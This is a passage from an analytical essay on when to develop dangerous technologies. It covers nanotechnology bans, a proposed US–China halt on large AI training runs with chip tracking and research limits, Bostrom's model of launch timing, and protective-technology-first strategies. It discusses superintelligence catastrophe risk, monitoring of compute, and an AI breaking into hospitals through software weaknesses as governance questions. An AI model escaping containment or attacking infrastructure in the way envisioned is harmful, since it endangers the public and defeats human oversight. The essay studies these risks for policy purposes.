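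To be responsible by the Center's definition, a programme would have to wait until all five conditions were met, so it would not be fast. One condition is preventing an arms race, which would probably take a treaty, and treaties can be slow. The Center could answer that governments should work on the conditions while engineers work on the technology, but the engineers might finish before the conditions are met.

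In *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* (2006), Robert Freitas argued that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous. He thought a ban would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise build defences. His main example was a machine that copies itself in the wild by consuming living things. He had concluded in 2000 that people could build effective defences against such machines, but only with a lot of work.

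Some evidence suggests that bans hold back legitimate research most. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that researchers usually work openly and depend on funding and prestige, so they obey bans that criminals ignore. Drug laws, for example, drastically reduced scientific research on drugs, but drug use remained widespread.

Freitas also quotes an example from the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and in the Second World War German missiles hit London rather than British missiles hitting Germany. This is weak evidence, because the British law covered only private experiments and the German missiles came from a large military programme almost seventy years later.

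Freitas's argument is strongest when attackers ignore a ban and defenders obey it. If the ban also delays attackers, people do not need the defences until later. The argument is much weaker if the technology requires facilities too large for anyone to develop it in secret.

Freitas did call for one ban, a moratorium from 2000 on machines that forage and copy themselves without human control, though he would have allowed software simulations of them. One reason this ban might work even if others fail is that most people would lose nothing by obeying it, since a nanofactory can make useful products without any machine that survives outdoors. Freitas still expected a few people to break such rules and wanted monitoring and defences ready for them.

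Others were less sure that speed was a good idea. In *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a review first published in 2015, Coefficient Giving described itself as "highly uncertain" about how to weigh the risks and benefits of accelerating the technology. Its doubts mattered in practice because it is a charitable funder and could have paid for faster work.

### Will somebody build it anyway?

The case for developing a technology early depends on the technology being hard to stop. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix claimed that molecular manufacturing would be.

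Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a much more general version of this idea. As Sandberg quotes it, the conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Sandberg's examples include the helicopter, which engineers built a few centuries after Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with a rotating screw.

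The conjecture doesn't include a date, so it could be true even if a ban delayed a technology for two hundred years. It therefore doesn't show that a ban wouldn't last as long as people needed. It also doesn't support a company's claim that a rival will build the same thing next year, which depends on the rival's abilities and intentions.

Sandberg's review of past bans is more useful for judging how long a delay might last. Governments successfully restricted human reproductive cloning, apparently because few people wanted it. An international protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, though countries went on to develop lasers that dazzle people. But American export controls did little to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, because people could easily copy the algorithms.

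Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, have strong incentives to do so, and answer to many different authorities. He writes, "None of the bans have been watertight".

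Training the largest frontier AI models takes big data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce. But companies and governments badly want these models, and better algorithms reduce the facilities a developer needs. A ban on molecular manufacturing would be easiest before the first nanofactory is built, because afterwards anyone with a copy could hide it. For both technologies, a ban that works today may not work in twenty years.

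Sandberg expects somebody to eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, regardless of government bans. This is a good reason to prepare defences, but it is a reason for developing technology faster only if people can't prepare those defences during a delay.

### Delay that also covers research and chips

Halting only the finished technology lets the tools for building it keep improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, therefore proposed restricting research as well. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

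The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover another model on that scale. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

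The paper proposes restricting research because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around the limits, as in the earlier example of Grok 4. At the threefold yearly saving it assumes, a job that takes 16 chips today would take one chip in about two and a half years. Without such restrictions, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the paper considers wrong even if it worked. The paper also warns of sudden discoveries such as the Transformer, which by one estimate gave developers about two years' worth of progress at once.

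The same restrictions would remove much of the overhang. Suppose a halt lasts ten years, chips improve by 49 per cent a year and a developer's budget stays the same. By the end, the developer could afford a training run 54 times larger. The table shows how many years of normal progress would have built up by then, calculated with the earlier formula.

| What happens to research during the halt | If algorithms normally improve 3-fold a year | If algorithms normally improve 10-fold a year |
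|---|---|---|
| Research continues | 5.5 years | 6.9 years |
| Research stops | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

Stopping research thus removes most of the expected jump even if chips keep improving. A developer that spent more than before could still make a bigger jump. If the research ban worked only partly, the figures would fall between the rows.

Yudkowsky and Soares would go further, with a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Scher and colleagues left chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, but they acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could then move quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

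The effects of a halt would also depend on how it ends. The draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a safety research field with years of success behind it and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. If governments met those conditions, development would resume slowly under supervision. But the draft acknowledges that the agreement might fail, and that leaders might abandon it and build superintelligence themselves if they feared a secret project. The limits would then end suddenly, which is when an overhang does the most harm.

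A halt of this kind needs nearly everyone to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without making others comply, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team replied to the objection that some countries would stay outside the agreement. The team accepted that research in those countries could, in an extreme case, cancel out the members' advantage in chips, but expected this to take a country with few chips many years.

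Members could also cheat, and research is harder to detect than a data centre. The draft relies on few people having the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Chips could help with the rest of the monitoring. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips send their computing totals directly to an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

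A ban on research could slow safety work too, because the same experiment can make an AI both safer and more capable. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow and exempt AI built for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. This would protect much useful work, but not research on making the most general systems safe, which the halt is supposed to allow time for.

Opponents also fear the powers that enforcement would require. Treder had already warned of abusive restrictions and constant surveillance in the case of nanotechnology, in IEET's *A Time to Prepare*. Scher and colleagues reply that freedom would be under greater threat without a halt, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They concede that there was no political will for their agreement in 2025. MIRI was still promoting it in its *Summary* in May 2026.

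### An early start and a slow finish

In 2023 Altman used the overhang argument to recommend an early start. He wrote on OpenAI's website that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff.

In an online debate about Altman's later plans for chip factories, reportedly worth up to $7 trillion, one critic used two thought experiments to show that speeding up AI doesn't always make takeoff slower. If a century of scientific progress happened overnight, powerful AI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everyone instead hibernated for twenty years, AI would come twenty years later, but takeoff would be just as fast.

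The critic concluded that anyone who wants a slow takeoff has to avoid increasing the supply of the scarcest input. For AI, many people think that input is chips. Someone who worked on AI chips replied that they are designed for particular kinds of model and might not run a very different AI. However, a factory can switch to other chips if those become more profitable, and a large enough supply of specialized chips would free older factories to make general ones.

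Whatever happens to chips, developers could try to slow down near the end. Suppose the basic twenty-year project starts today at normal effort, reaches the halfway point in 4.3 years, and then continues at a quarter of that effort. The second half takes 4.1 years instead of 1.7, and the technology arrives 8.4 years from now. After a ten-year delay, the technology would arrive in 10.6 years, but developers would finish the second half in about three months. A slow finish is therefore much better than a delay if governments act only when they see a nearly finished product.

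The difficulty is making developers slow down when they are closest to the reward. In the example, a single rival that kept working at normal effort would finish more than two years earlier than those that slowed down.

#### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends a similar pattern for superintelligence, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He asks what timing would be best for people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would let medicine extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On that assumption, launching immediately increases life expectancy unless it has more than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages about 40 years.

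Waiting can be better still if safety research reduces the danger. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The formula balances the safety gained by waiting against the deaths that happen during the wait. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, people should wait 9.4 years, until it is about 19 per cent. If research halves it every year, they should wait 3.9 years, until it is about 3 per cent. If research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement.

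Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to be moderate until developers have a system capable of human-level work, very fast for the next few weeks or months while researchers test that system, and still fast for about another year. Progress then slows because the easy improvements have been made. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In some cases it is also worth building the system sooner, so that people can use the fast period without waiting too long overall.

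Scher and colleagues disagree with Bostrom about where to stop. Bostrom's plan requires developers to recognize the stopping point before they reach it, and to keep the system safely contained while they study it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, so developers who plan to pause at the last moment may pause too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who might run it, which is harder than preventing its training.

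His conclusion also depends on counting only people alive today. Suppose instead that only humanity's survival matters, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, a similar calculation gives a best wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4. The wait is longer because a year of ordinary deaths is a large loss for people alive today but hardly affects whether humanity survives.

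Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the question of future generations to later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote its nautical slogan to support acceleration in general. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but thought it could be part of a broader view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström read the paper as mostly favouring rushing, which he called abhorrent in present circumstances.

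Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including overhang, militarization and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead by taking extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates any lead is now only a few months. He thinks if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

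#### Asking for an extra year or two

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sought "an extra year or two" in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

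Two extra years would be about as long as it took to produce the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, but less time than the average major American regulation takes. If companies added those years by working more slowly, the technology would take longer to develop as well as arriving later, so even governments that react late would benefit. If companies instead stopped completely and then rushed to catch up, those governments could gain very little.

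The companies have agreed more readily on inspection than on speed. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Evaluators and auditors may notice when a company should slow down, but the company still has to act, and each company has an incentive to wait for the others. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some training on their own, but only briefly or in part.

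### Bringing protective technologies first

Another approach is differential technology development, which Sandberg defines as using the relative timing of technologies to reduce risk. This means speeding up technologies that make others safer and, where possible, slowing down dangerous ones. Sandberg prefers to focus on speeding up protective technologies because people so often get around bans.

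A protective technology might make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it or replace it. In China's Warring States period, for example, the followers of Mo Zi developed methods of defending cities and taught them to states under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg thinks that inventing vaccines before long sea voyages began would have prevented the massive pandemics in the Americas.

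Speeding up a safeguard can be much more efficient than delaying the danger. Suppose the basic project will produce a dangerous technology in 6.0 years, and a safeguard against it will take 8.0. A government would have to delay the project's start by 6.4 years to close this two-year gap, because tools would improve in the meantime and development would then take only 1.6 years. If the same tools help the safeguard, its developers could instead close the gap with just over twice the effort.

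Building a safeguard before the dangerous technology works only if people can identify the safeguard in advance and build it without that technology. A detector for a known poison may meet both conditions, but a method for controlling superintelligence may meet neither if researchers have to study something close to superintelligence before they know whether the method works. Safety research can also help developers build more capable systems, which makes the danger arrive sooner.

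Defences may fail for other reasons too. Scher and colleagues argue that some dangers, possibly including biological weapons, are cheap to create and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a time. An AI that finds weaknesses in software could break into hospitals and power stations before defenders have fixed all the weaknesses. Changing the order helps here only if defenders get the tools early enough to finish the repairs.

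Freitas's advice combines well with this strategy. He wanted responsible groups to develop defences quickly while governments slowed less responsible groups. A government could follow part of this advice by paying for environmental monitoring before anyone tried to build an assembler.

### Is it safer to go fast in general?

Robin Hanson's *Tiptoe Or Dash To Future?* asks whether faster or slower economic growth is better while humanity is still small and easy to destroy. Running is the best way to stay dry when crossing a street in the rain, but a minefield should be crossed slowly and carefully. Hanson gives two reasons for faster growth. Before reaching the next stage, humanity might exhaust the resources that today's technology needs, and every year brings some chance that a reckless leader or a natural disaster will ruin everything.

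The second reason holds only if growth shortens the time to safety by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Suppose safety is a century away at present growth rates and each year carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster. Humanity then has a 37 per cent chance of reaching safety. If growth doubles and safety is only fifty years away, the chance rises to 61 per cent if the yearly risk stays the same, but is 36 per cent if the yearly risk also doubles.

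Hanson guesses that going fast is better overall but calls it an open question. His reason to go slowly is that a limited number of thoughtful people can study new technologies. If fewer changes arrive each year, each gets more attention, which may lead to better policy.

Slowing the whole economy is very different from delaying one technology, because the tools also improve more slowly. If tools in the basic model doubled in power every four years instead of two, a project that started today would take 8.6 years instead of 6.0. Governments would have more warning and no overhang would build up, but people would also wait longer for medicines, cheaper energy and every safeguard that depends on the same tools.

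### What each strategy has to assume

| Premise | Early development | Delay that covers research and chips | Early start, slow finish | Protective technologies first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody less careful will build the technology soon if responsible developers don't | Yes | No | Only to justify hurrying at the start | No |
| Leading developers will obey common limits | Only on the most dangerous uses | Yes, possibly for decades | Yes, for months or years near the end | No, unless the plan also slows the dangerous technology |
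| Governments can stop the tools and methods from improving | No | Yes, at least for research | No | No |
| People can tell when the technology is about to become dangerous | Yes, to know what is safe | No, if the halt begins early enough | Yes | No |
| People can build safeguards before the technology exists | No, though it helps | Yes, or the halt may never end | Only partly | Yes |
| Working with early versions teaches people much more than working without them | Yes | No | Yes | No |
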